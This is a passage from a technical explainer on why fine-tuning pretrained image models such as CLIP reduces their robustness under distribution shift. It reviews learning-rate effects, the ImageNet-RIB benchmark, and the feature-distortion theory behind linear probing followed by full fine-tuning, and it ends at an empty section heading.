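That result rules out only the simplest version of the forgetting explanation, in which a network that can still do its old task is also robust on its new one. The CIFAR-10 head was new and separate, and the replayed images did not require it to use the features in the same way as the ImageNet head. The BiT results point in the same direction, since a head can lose effective robustness while the features beneath it are frozen.

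The team next tried keeping the old head as well. Most BiT models had some effective robustness when the team applied their ImageNet heads directly to CIFAR-10, using a list of which ImageNet classes belong to which CIFAR-10 class. To test whether fine-tuning from that head instead of a random one would preserve this robustness, the team trained the head of a large BiT model, first on CIFAR-10 alone and then with replayed ImageNet images that now shared the same head. Neither version ended with significantly more effective robustness.

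They also added a penalty for moving the head's weights away from their pretrained values. A weak penalty slightly lowered accuracy without improving robustness, and a strong one kept the model from reaching high accuracy.

Since hard images had raised effective robustness, the last group of attempts varied the difficulty of the training data over time. One schedule started with all of CIFAR-10 and gradually removed the easiest images until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 remained in the final epoch. This hardly changed the curve. Switching an already accurate network to hard images restored some of the effective robustness it had lost, but also lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy.

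These negative results make it unlikely that any of the methods, in the form the team tried, preserves most of the surplus at high accuracy. But all of the experiments used CIFAR-10, where a highly accurate model has little room for a surplus. At 95% accuracy, even a model that lost no accuracy under shift would be only about 7 points above the trend. CIFAR-10.1 also has just 2,000 images, so at 88% accuracy sampling error alone is about 1.4 points in either direction (somewhat less when comparing two models on the same images). A remedy that saved half a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

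## What determines how much robustness is lost

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's robustness in two ways. The model may move back towards the baseline trend even as its accuracy under distribution shift improves. Or its accuracy under shift may fall, in which case anyone who mainly cares about shifted images would be better off with the pretrained model. Effective robustness declines in both cases, but relative robustness is negative only in the second.

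### What full fine-tuning does to CLIP on each shift

Both kinds of loss occur in the same CLIP model, depending on the test set. The table gives the accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues reported for ViT-L/14@336px before and after training on ImageNet, and for their own linear probe.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Change with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
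| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shift sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

On ImageNetV2, the model only falls back to the trend. That set closely resembles ImageNet, so most of what the model learns from ImageNet photographs also helps there. On the other four sets the model gets worse, and on ImageNet-A it makes about 55% more mistakes than before fine-tuning.

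Linear probing reduces robustness much less than full fine-tuning does. Its accuracy is one point lower on ImageNet but four points higher on average under shift. Because the fully fine-tuned model is more accurate on ImageNet, any rising baseline trend predicts higher accuracy for it under shift. Its effective robustness is therefore lower than the linear probe's by at least the difference in raw accuracy, which is 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 10.7 on ImageNet-A.

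The share of the loss that occurs only when the features change varies a lot between test sets. On ImageNet-Sketch, a linear probe, which leaves the features unchanged, loses 2.2 of the 3.0 points that full fine-tuning loses, but on ImageNet-A it loses only 1.6 of the 12.3.

Linear probing isn't always the safer choice. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of fine-tuning their vision transformer on six image styles. Linear probing gave the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar styles, 61% on average, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%. Their model had no zero-shot head for fine-tuning to damage, and its frozen features may have been too weak for the task. The style of the fine-tuning images mattered about as much as the method. Models fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, the style closest to the pretraining data, averaged 64% on the other styles, compared with 73% for models fine-tuned on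 infographics.

### A model can only lose what it has

Performance on unfamiliar images can fall outright only if the zero-shot model was already good at the task. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, full fine-tuning raises zero-shot CLIP's macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight, from 15.5 to 39.9 out of 100 on images from new cameras. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rises from 23.8% to 46.0%. In-distribution scores rise even more in both cases, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images widens, but the fine-tuned model is still better on both.

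Zero-shot CLIP gets 95.8% on one set of video frames, and training only a linear head on ImageNet lowers that to 66.5%. Part of this drop may occur because ImageNet's classes don't map neatly onto the video set's.

Wortsman and colleagues also fully fine-tuned ALIGN, BASIC and a JFT model on ImageNet. ALIGN and BASIC are image-text models similar to CLIP, and the JFT model is a vision transformer trained on labelled images.

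| Model | ImageNet, before and after | Average under shift, before and after | Change under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 → 81.3 | 58.1 → 53.8 | −4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 → 86.2 | 73.4 → 68.6 | −4.8 |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 → 85.4 | 65.3 → 69.8 | +4.5 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 → 88.2 | 74.6 → 75.0 | +0.4 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 → 86.2 | 74.5 → 73.2 | −1.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 → 87.5 | 84.1 → 76.3 | −7.8 |

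BASIC-L had the worst result. It gained less than two points on ImageNet, lost 13.6 on ImageNet-A, and even lost 0.7 on ImageNetV2. It also started highest, which fits the idea that better zero-shot models have more robustness to lose. But the smaller CLIP model started lowest and still lost 4.3 points, so the starting level can't be the whole explanation.

The training recipes differ too. The BASIC models trained on half of the ImageNet training data with a contrastive loss, the image-text matching objective from pretraining, while the CLIP models used the ordinary classification loss. Because of these differences, the table should not be read as a ranking of pretraining methods.

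### The learning rate

Fine-tuning settings can greatly affect how much robustness a model loses, even when the model is the same. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet many times, varying one training setting at a time. In the most striking comparison, two ten-epoch runs used learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights). Their ImageNet accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but their accuracies under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

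This makes it hard to choose a learning rate. The usual method is to try several and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out images from the same source. ImageNet's validation set has about 50,000 images, so at 81% accuracy the sampling error on one measurement is about 0.3 points in either direction. Accuracy on this set barely distinguishes the two runs, and it gives no information about the 8 points.

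Hyperparameter tuning can also reduce robustness when validation accuracy clearly favors one setting. Raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under distribution shift by 8 points. Someone selecting on ImageNet accuracy would choose the larger rate. Changing the number of epochs had similar effects, and stronger data augmentation didn't change this pattern. Only weight-averaging methods, such as WiSE-FT, gave a better trade-off than adjusting hyperparameters.

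These results seem to contradict Andreassen and colleagues, who found that changing the learning rate a hundredfold hardly altered their curves. One team reports raw accuracy under shift and the other effective robustness, but that doesn't resolve the conflict. On the trend, a difference of 0.3 points on ImageNet corresponds to less than half a point on ImageNetV2. Even a much steeper trend would leave most of an 8-point gap unexplained, so the two CLIP runs must also differ in effective robustness.

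The choice of shifts and models is a better explanation. Most of the earlier curves use ImageNetV2 or CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is mild, and the BiT curves come from linear probing. Training a head on frozen features is a convex problem, so any learning rate that trains the head to completion should produce roughly the same classifier. When all the weights are trained, different learning rates can lead to different networks that fit ImageNet equally well. This is a guess, but it would explain why the learning rate matters so much for fully fine-tuned CLIP.

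### Comparing methods at the same learning rate

If the learning rate has such a large effect, a difference between two fine-tuning methods may come from their learning rates. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) tried to separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate by comparing full fine-tuning of the image encoder with LoRA at the same four learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00005. LoRA keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. Xia fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on two datasets, EuroSAT (satellite images) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds), with five random seeds for each combination of method, learning rate and dataset, for a total of 80 runs.

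After each run he tested the model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday classes. The original CLIP model scored 60.2%. Averaged over the learning rates, the results were:

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Accuracy on that data | CIFAR-100 zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 99.0 | 11.3 |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.6 | 45.1 |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.9 | 8.5 |
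| Pets | LoRA | 70.8 | 58.0 |

As Xia notes, the averages overstate LoRA's retention on Pets, because at the lowest learning rate LoRA hardly learned the task (19% accuracy) and so had little opportunity to forget. A fairer comparison uses each method's best setting, where LoRA reached 91.9% on Pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning reached 91.2% and kept 5.0%. LoRA's advantage in this experiment therefore doesn't come from undertraining.

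The pattern Wortsman and colleagues found was more extreme in a separate sweep of full fine-tuning on EuroSAT. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 lowered EuroSAT accuracy from 99.3% to 98.9%, but it lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 12.7% to 2.1%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

None of these figures measures effective robustness. CIFAR-100 has different classes from the fine-tuning data, so Xia measured whether the model could still do an unrelated task. That task also relies on image vectors staying aligned with the text encoder's vectors, and training a classifier on satellite images doesn't require the image encoder to preserve that alignment. A model could fail this test badly and still recognise the classes it was fine-tuned on in unfamiliar pictures. The experiment is better evidence about forgetting in general than about how CLIP would handle unusual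 satellite photographs.

Xia also looked at how widely the encoder's attention was spread over each image. Models with broader attention tended to do better on CIFAR-100, with correlations of 0.61 for the EuroSAT runs and 0.90 for the Pets runs. He uses attention spread to describe how much a model has changed and does not claim that narrower attention causes the loss.

### Few training examples

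When fine-tuned on ImageNet, CLIP tends to lose more robustness if it sees fewer images. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 with 1, 5 or about 13 images per class, first training a new head and then all the weights. The table combines their published scores with the constants of their baseline trend, which together determine the fine-tuned models' ImageNet accuracies.

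| Images per class | ImageNet | Average under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 68 | 57.4 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 31 | 23.2 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 60 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| About 13 | 69 | 44.7 | 17.1 |

The effective robustness figures are much higher than those in the worked example on ImageNetV2 because they are averages over all five shift sets and are measured against a baseline from self-supervised models, which were trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. The figures are useful only for comparing rows.

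When fine-tuned on about 13 images per class, or some 13,000 in total, the model is as accurate on ImageNet as the zero-shot model but almost 13 points less accurate under distribution shift (first and last rows). Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that on ImageNet it is better not to use such limited data at all.

Much of this loss probably comes from the new head. The procedure replaces the head that CLIP builds from class names with one learned from a few images, and one image per class is far too few to learn a good head. Radford and colleagues' linear heads showed the same pattern at about 16 images per class.

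On iWildCam, however, fine-tuning on more images makes CLIP much more accurate on new cameras even as its effective robustness falls. Zero-shot CLIP gets 16.8% average per-class accuracy on those cameras, while the same fine-tuning procedure gets 20.5% with about 1,400 images, 25.1% with 13,000 and 33.9% with the full training set. Effective robustness drops from +3.6 points with the fewest images to −3.6 with the most, which is slightly below the trend. With few images, DINO, a self-supervised model pretrained only on ImageNet, did better than CLIP on both iWildCam and a set of tissue slides.

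The tissue slides also show that in-distribution accuracy can reveal little about robustness. With the smallest training set, the accuracy of two CLIP runs using the same procedure had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on slides from familiar hospitals and 6.6 points on slides from a new one. Two runs are very few, but this resembles the learning-rate result, even though the settings were not deliberately changed. Among the settings that fit the training data and did best on validation, Singh and colleagues chose the smallest learning rate.

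### Does more varied pretraining data help?

The models with the largest initial surpluses learned from datasets that were both large and varied, so it is hard to say whether size or variety is responsible. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed size and variety separately. They pretrained standard networks on altered versions of ImageNet and iNaturalist (a collection of plant and animal photographs), fine-tuned them on iWildCam, and measured how far the resulting models lay above the trend for networks trained from scratch.

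iWildCam suits this purpose because ImageNet pretraining gives a lasting surplus there. The team checked several architectures over 12 epochs of fine-tuning and found that they stayed near the trend line for pretrained models, with no systematic drift towards the lower line for networks trained from scratch. The rise and fall that Andreassen and colleagues saw is therefore not universal.

The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images was no better than training from scratch, but pretraining on 25,000 clearly improved robustness, even though the fine-tuning set is several times larger. More pretraining images improved it further.

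The variety of the pretraining data mattered surprisingly little once the number of images was fixed. Using four times as many classes with a quarter as many images in each made no difference, and neither did drawing each broad class from more subclasses. Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on its animals, even though iWildCam consists entirely of animals. The team checked whether the object images also contained animals and estimated that only about 1% of images contained both.

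The level of detail in the pretraining labels had a modest effect on robustness. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered it slightly, and merging them into 17 lowered it further, but pretraining with even five very broad classes was much better than no pretraining.

Computer-generated fractals helped less than natural photographs, even with ten times as many fractals. Realistic synthetic pictures from an image generator helped more than fractals. So the images apparently need to look somewhat like the real world, but beyond that their subject hardly matters, at least for this one task.

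This study measures robustness only after fine-tuning. It can't show how much robustness was lost during fine-tuning, because the networks couldn't recognise iWildCam's species beforehand. Its main experiments also use at most ImageNet's 1.28 million pretraining images, far fewer than CLIP used.

### When the largest pretraining datasets do worst

At that larger scale, more pretraining data can come with a much bigger loss of robustness. Hwang and colleagues studied this with a benchmark they built, called ImageNet-RIB. It has eight datasets: the five ImageNet shift sets, cartoon and drawing versions of ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on that dataset and tested it on the other seven.

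For fine-tuning dataset $i$, the score is the average change in accuracy on the others:

$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of datasets, $A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ is its accuracy there after fine-tuning on dataset $i$. The average of the eight scores is the mean robustness improvement, or mRI.

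mRI measures relative robustness, so unlike effective robustness, it doesn't account for how much the model improved on the fine-tuning data. A model that lost its effective robustness and fell back to the trend would still have a positive mRI. However, mRI needs no baseline trend, so it avoids the dispute over fair baselines.

The table shows results for full fine-tuning of one architecture, ViT-B/16. Most of the models had already been trained on ImageNet, which gave them a common head. AugReg is a recipe of data augmentation and regularisation. The averages before fine-tuning are calculated from the accuracies on the individual datasets, and adding the mRI gives the averages afterwards.

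| Pretraining data | Average before | mRI | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, AugReg | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B, two billion image-text pairs | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

After full fine-tuning, the two CLIP models went from best to worst in robustness. They lost only 2.0 points each with linear probing, which leaves the features unchanged, so the larger loss depends on changing the features.

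A higher starting point does not by itself explain a larger loss, since the ImageNet-21k model started within four points of the LAION-2B model but lost only 5.5. Hwang and colleagues also considered overfitting, but the CLIP models learned the fine-tuning data more slowly than the ImageNet-21k model, and their robustness dropped early in training. Large losses also occur without cartoons or sketches in the fine-tuning data. The LAION-2B model lost 32 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch after fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs in ImageNet's validation set, while the supervised ImageNet-1k model gained slightly on both.

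That last test also addresses a weakness of the benchmark. Some of its datasets contain only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so a model fine-tuned on them may stop predicting the others. The validation set has all 1,000 classes, and the CLIP models still collapsed.

Among CLIP models, those pretrained on more data seem to lose more robustness. The team fine-tuned ViT-B/32 versions that kept their zero-shot heads and had no extra training on ImageNet. The mRI was −7.3 for a model pretrained on 100 million LAION pairs, −23.8 for 400 million and −33.0 for two billion. Their accuracies before fine-tuning were 38.6%, 42.6% and 48.7%, so the model pretrained on the least data was well ahead of the other two afterward. When the team fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet, accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell further with smaller subsets.

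The comparison with supervised models is less conclusive. The largest supervised dataset in the study has 14 million images, so the study can't show whether supervised pretraining on two billion images would better preserve robustness during fine-tuning.

How much robustness is lost also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and on its learning rate. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. Work on fine-tuning CLIP usually uses the AdamW optimiser with a rate around 0.00001. With those AdamW settings, the LAION-2B model's mRI improved from −38.1 to −4.8 and the OpenAI model's from −38.0 to −5.7, while the models still fit the fine-tuning data almost perfectly. But with AdamW at 0.001, even the supervised models lost 30 and 49 points.

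The CLIP models still lose the most accuracy under the gentler settings, as Hwang and colleagues stress. But even after losing 4.8 points, the LAION-2B model would average 56.7%, at least 12 points above the ImageNet-1k model. The claim that more pretraining data leaves a model worse off after fine-tuning therefore holds for the SGD recipe, but under ordinary CLIP settings the LAION-2B model is still a better choice than the ImageNet-1k one.

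Lowering the learning rate under SGD doesn't have the same benefit. It slows the forgetting, but by the time the model has fit the new data, its mRI is again far below that of the ImageNet-21k model. CLIP models with very large pretraining sets probably tolerate a narrower range of training recipes, especially on small datasets.

An appendix repeats part of the benchmark with effective robustness instead of mRI. Every model scores below zero on this measure, partly because of the missing classes. The LAION-2B model is still the worst after full fine-tuning, at −31.7 points compared with −17.6 for the ImageNet-1k model.

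It is not known why the CLIP models are so fragile. Hwang and colleagues compared the models' internal representations before and after fine-tuning and found an unusually large change in one layer of the sixth transformer block. The change was largest in the models with the largest pretraining sets. Freezing that layer made the LAION-2B model's mRI worse, lowering it from −38.1 to −50.1, which suggests that the layer is not the source of the problem.

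## Why updating all the weights can harm accuracy under shift, and what training the head first does

The largest losses described so far occur only when fine-tuning changes the feature extractor. In Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, CLIP lost 38 points when SGD updated all its weights but only 2 when it updated the head alone. In the best-known explanation, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning moves the features of images like those in the training set more than the features of other images. The head adapts to the moved features and then works poorly on the others. This feature distortion, as they call it, happens because the head usually starts out random, so they propose training the head first.

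### Which features the gradient can change

Kumar and colleagues prove their results for a two-layer linear network,

$$f(x) = v^\top B x.$$

Here $x$ is an input with $d$ coordinates, the feature extractor $B$ is a $k \times d$ matrix that maps $x$ to $k$ features, and the head $v$ turns those features into one number, so the task is regression rather than classification. The network computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, but training it is still hard to analyse because $v$ and $B$ are multiplied together.

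Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ the correct outputs. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the feature extractor is

$$\nabla_B \hat{L} = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The gradient ends in the factor $X$, so if a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$ and the gradient has no effect on $Bu$. Training therefore never changes the pretrained features of an input in that direction, though it generally does change features in directions that the training data span.

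Fine-tuning can leave many input directions untouched. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions, which leaves the other 5,000 untouched. They assume that shifted inputs have components outside the span of the training data. Fine-tuning changes the head, which all inputs share, but not the features of those components.

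### An example in two dimensions

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the correct output is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. The pretrained model has a single feature with these weights, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, so the ideal head multiplies it by 1. All the fine-tuning inputs lie along $(1, 0)$.

Linear probing keeps $b$ fixed and solves $0.6v = 0.6$ for the head $v$. This gives $v = 1$, which makes the model correct on every input, including $(0, 1)$, where the correct output is 0.8 and the training data provide no information.

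Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 also fits the training data, but it changes both $v$ and $b_1$, while $b_2$ stays at 0.8. With very small steps, $v$ changes in proportion to $b_1$ and $b_1$ in proportion to $v$, both multiplied by the same remaining error. So $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, and $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 0.36. Training ends when $v b_1 = 0.6$. Solving the two equations gives $b_1 \approx 0.898$ and $v \approx 0.668$.

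At $(0, 1)$ this network predicts $0.668 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53$ instead of 0.8. The head fit the training data without reaching 1 because $b_1$ grew, so it is too small for the second coordinate, where the feature didn't grow.

If fine-tuning starts from the probed head, $v = 1$, the training error is already zero. The gradient is zero too, so nothing moves and the network stays right everywhere. The same equations give the result for other starting heads:

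| Starting head | Final $b_1$ | Final head | Prediction at (0, 1), correct value 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.600 | −1.000 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.898 | 0.668 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.740 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.645 | 0.930 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.80 |

All five networks fit the training data perfectly, so in-distribution accuracy can't distinguish them. The head that starts at −1 has the worst result. It never becomes positive, and training flips the sign of $b_1$ instead.

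### A lower bound on the error under shift

Theorem 3.3 in the paper generalises the example. In words, if the head starts out misaligned and the pretrained features are good, then full fine-tuning has a substantial error under shift at every moment of training. In symbols,

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right),$$

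where $L_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on shifted inputs. The other quantities are:

- $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of the shifted inputs' coordinates. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$, is large when shifted inputs vary a lot in every direction.
- $R_0$ is the set of directions to which the pretrained features respond, and $S^\perp$ is the set of directions absent from the training data. The cosine of the largest angle between them is 0 if some combination of features responds only to directions in the training data. It is 1 if all the features respond only to directions outside the training data.
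- $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ holds the correct weights, which combine an ideal feature extractor $B_\star$ with an ideal head $v_\star$.
- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ is the alignment error of the starting head $v_0$.
- $\epsilon$ is the distance between the pretrained feature extractor and the ideal one, ignoring rotations, which the head can undo.

In the example with a starting head of 0, $\varphi$ and $\|w_\star\|$ are 1, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the cosine is 0.8. If the shifted inputs vary by one unit in each direction, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.20, and the actual error after training is 0.27. But the proof drops constant factors, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for computing it.

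The bound can also be very loose. A starting head of −1 gives the worst network in the table, but the formula gives no minimum for it because squaring removes the sign and makes the alignment error zero.

$\epsilon$ appears in the bound with a minus sign, so worse pretrained features weaken the bound. Kumar and colleagues explain that errors from pretraining and fine-tuning might cancel, which they think is unlikely but could not rule out. The theorem also guarantees an error only in some directions outside the training data, though they conjecture that a better proof would extend it to all of them.

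### Why the error never disappears

The proof works backwards from the assumption that, at some point during fine-tuning, the network has almost no error on shifted inputs. In directions absent from the training data, its features are still the pretrained ones, which are nearly ideal. The head must therefore be close to $v_\star$ to give the right outputs there.

Training in very small steps also keeps the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$ constant, just as it kept $b_1^2 - v^2$ constant in the example. Multiplying this matrix by $v_\star$ on both sides, before training and at the moment in question, gives

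$$(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B_0^\top v_\star\|^2 = (v^\top v_\star)^2 - \|B^\top v_\star\|^2.$$

The norms of $B_0^\top v_\star$ and $B^\top v_\star$ are nearly equal because both vectors are close to $w_\star$. The first is close because pretraining was good, and the second because the network is nearly right and its head is near $v_\star$. The norms therefore cancel, leaving $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 \approx (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$, so the starting head must have had almost no alignment error. If the starting head did have a significant alignment error, the network can't have been nearly right at any point in training.

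Linear probing doesn't face this problem. With perfect features, and under mild conditions on the training data, it has no error under shift. Kumar and colleagues also prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's error under shift becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning does better in-distribution because, when the features are imperfect, usually no head fits the data exactly, but full fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

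### Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning

LP-FT is an attempt to get the advantages of both methods. Practitioners had used it before as a rule of thumb, but not to improve robustness. It has three steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained feature extractor and train a head on the target dataset.
2. Use this head, rather than a random one, as the starting point for fine-tuning.
3. Unfreeze the feature extractor and train all the weights, choosing the learning rate and the stopping point by in-distribution validation accuracy.

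Training the head first takes little compute because the features don't change. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues gave each stage five epochs, compared with ten for linear probing or full fine-tuning alone.

The proof that LP-FT works covers only perfect pretrained features. In that case, linear probing already finds the ideal head, so the gradient is zero and the fine-tuning step changes nothing, as in the bottom row of the example's table. The paper presents this as a preliminary result. For imperfect features, it proves that full fine-tuning does badly from a bad head, but not that it does well from a good one, so the evidence for LP-FT in that case is experimental.

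They tested the three methods on ten shifts. Besides CIFAR-10.1 and four of the five ImageNet shift sets (all but ObjectNet), these were:

- STL, another set of small pictures, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes
- Entity-30 and Living-17, where the subtypes within each class change, for example from black bears and sloth bears to brown bears and polar bears
- DomainNet, where models train on sketches and then classify photographs, paintings and clip art
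- FMoW, where models train on satellite images of North America and then classify images of Africa and Europe

The ImageNet runs used CLIP ViT-B/16. The rest used ResNet-50 networks, with CLIP pretraining for DomainNet and self-supervised pretraining for the others.

| Shifted test set | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
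| Entity-30 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Average under shift | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average in-distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Linear probing beats full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. It loses on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two that replicate original test sets. This fits the theory, because images so similar to the training data have only small components in the directions that training left unchanged. LP-FT is best or roughly tied for best on every shift and has the highest in-distribution average.

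The theory also requires good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older, weaker self-supervised model, full fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy under shift and linear probing reached 66%. Weak features may also explain why linear probing was the worst of seven methods for Li and colleagues' vision transformer.

LP-FT beats full fine-tuning by an average of 9.6 points, and about 70% of that advantage comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, all of which involve CLIP models. CLIP's features again appear unusually easy to damage on Living-17. In the main experiment there, which used a self-supervised ResNet-50, full fine-tuning trailed linear probing by 4.4 points. With a CLIP ResNet-50, the gap grew to 11.3 points. LP-FT closed most of it but still ended 1.6 points behind linear probing.

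### How much of the gain comes from the learning rate?

The ImageNet comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of training the head first. Kumar and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001 for full fine-tuning but from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the second stage of LP-FT. They chose the lower range because their other experiments suggested that LP-FT works best at a lower rate, and they report that the comparisons were not very sensitive to this choice. But Wortsman and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at two different learning rates could have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet and differ by as much as 8 points under shift.

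*Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) uses a stronger version of full fine-tuning as its baseline, with the same CLIP model fine-tuned from its zero-shot head. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Source | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nam and colleagues | 68.2 | 59.3 |
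| Full fine-tuning, random head | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, zero-shot head | Nam and colleagues | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| LP-FT | Kumar and colleagues | 81.7 | 60.5 |

Against this baseline, LP-FT's advantage under shift falls from 12.4 points to 3.4, and its ImageNet accuracy is about a point lower than the baseline's. The two teams' training recipes also differ in other ways, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of the starting head from that of the learning rate. But someone who already has a zero-shot head and a carefully chosen learning rate should expect a much smaller benefit from LP-FT than the original results suggest.

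### Does LP-FT keep effective robustness?

Higher accuracy under shift could simply come from a better classifier, so the table compares LP-FT with the baseline trend by applying Andreassen and colleagues' fit for ImageNetV2 to the same CLIP model. The zero-shot scores come from Nam and colleagues, and the others come from Kumar and colleagues.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
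|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 | +6.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.7 | 69.7 | 68.4 | +1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.7 | 71.5 | 70.9 | +0.6 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 71.6 | 70.9 | +0.7 |

On ImageNetV2, LP-FT keeps about a tenth of the zero-shot model's effective robustness, no more than full fine-tuning does. Sampling error is a little under one point, so the effective robustness left after either method is not clearly different from zero. On CIFAR-10.1, using the fit for that test set, effective robustness is −0.2 points after full fine-tuning, +0.4 after linear probing and +0.6 after LP-FT, all within sampling error of zero.

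The larger shifts are different. LP-FT and full fine-tuning have the same ImageNet accuracy here, 81.7%, so the difference in their effective robustness is just the difference in their raw scores: 20.5 points on ImageNet-R, 7.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 21.3 on ImageNet-A. (A better learning rate for full fine-tuning would presumably shrink all three.)

Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison on STL, using checkpoints at which both methods had 97.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. LP-FT scored 90.2% under shift, and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

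LP-FT still loses effective robustness on some of the larger shifts compared with the zero-shot model. Its accuracy is 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-R and 3.0 points lower on ImageNet-A, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 13.5 points higher. In these experiments, LP-FT avoided much of the extra damage caused by full fine-tuning, but the model still moved back towards the trend.

### Do the features move as the theory predicts?

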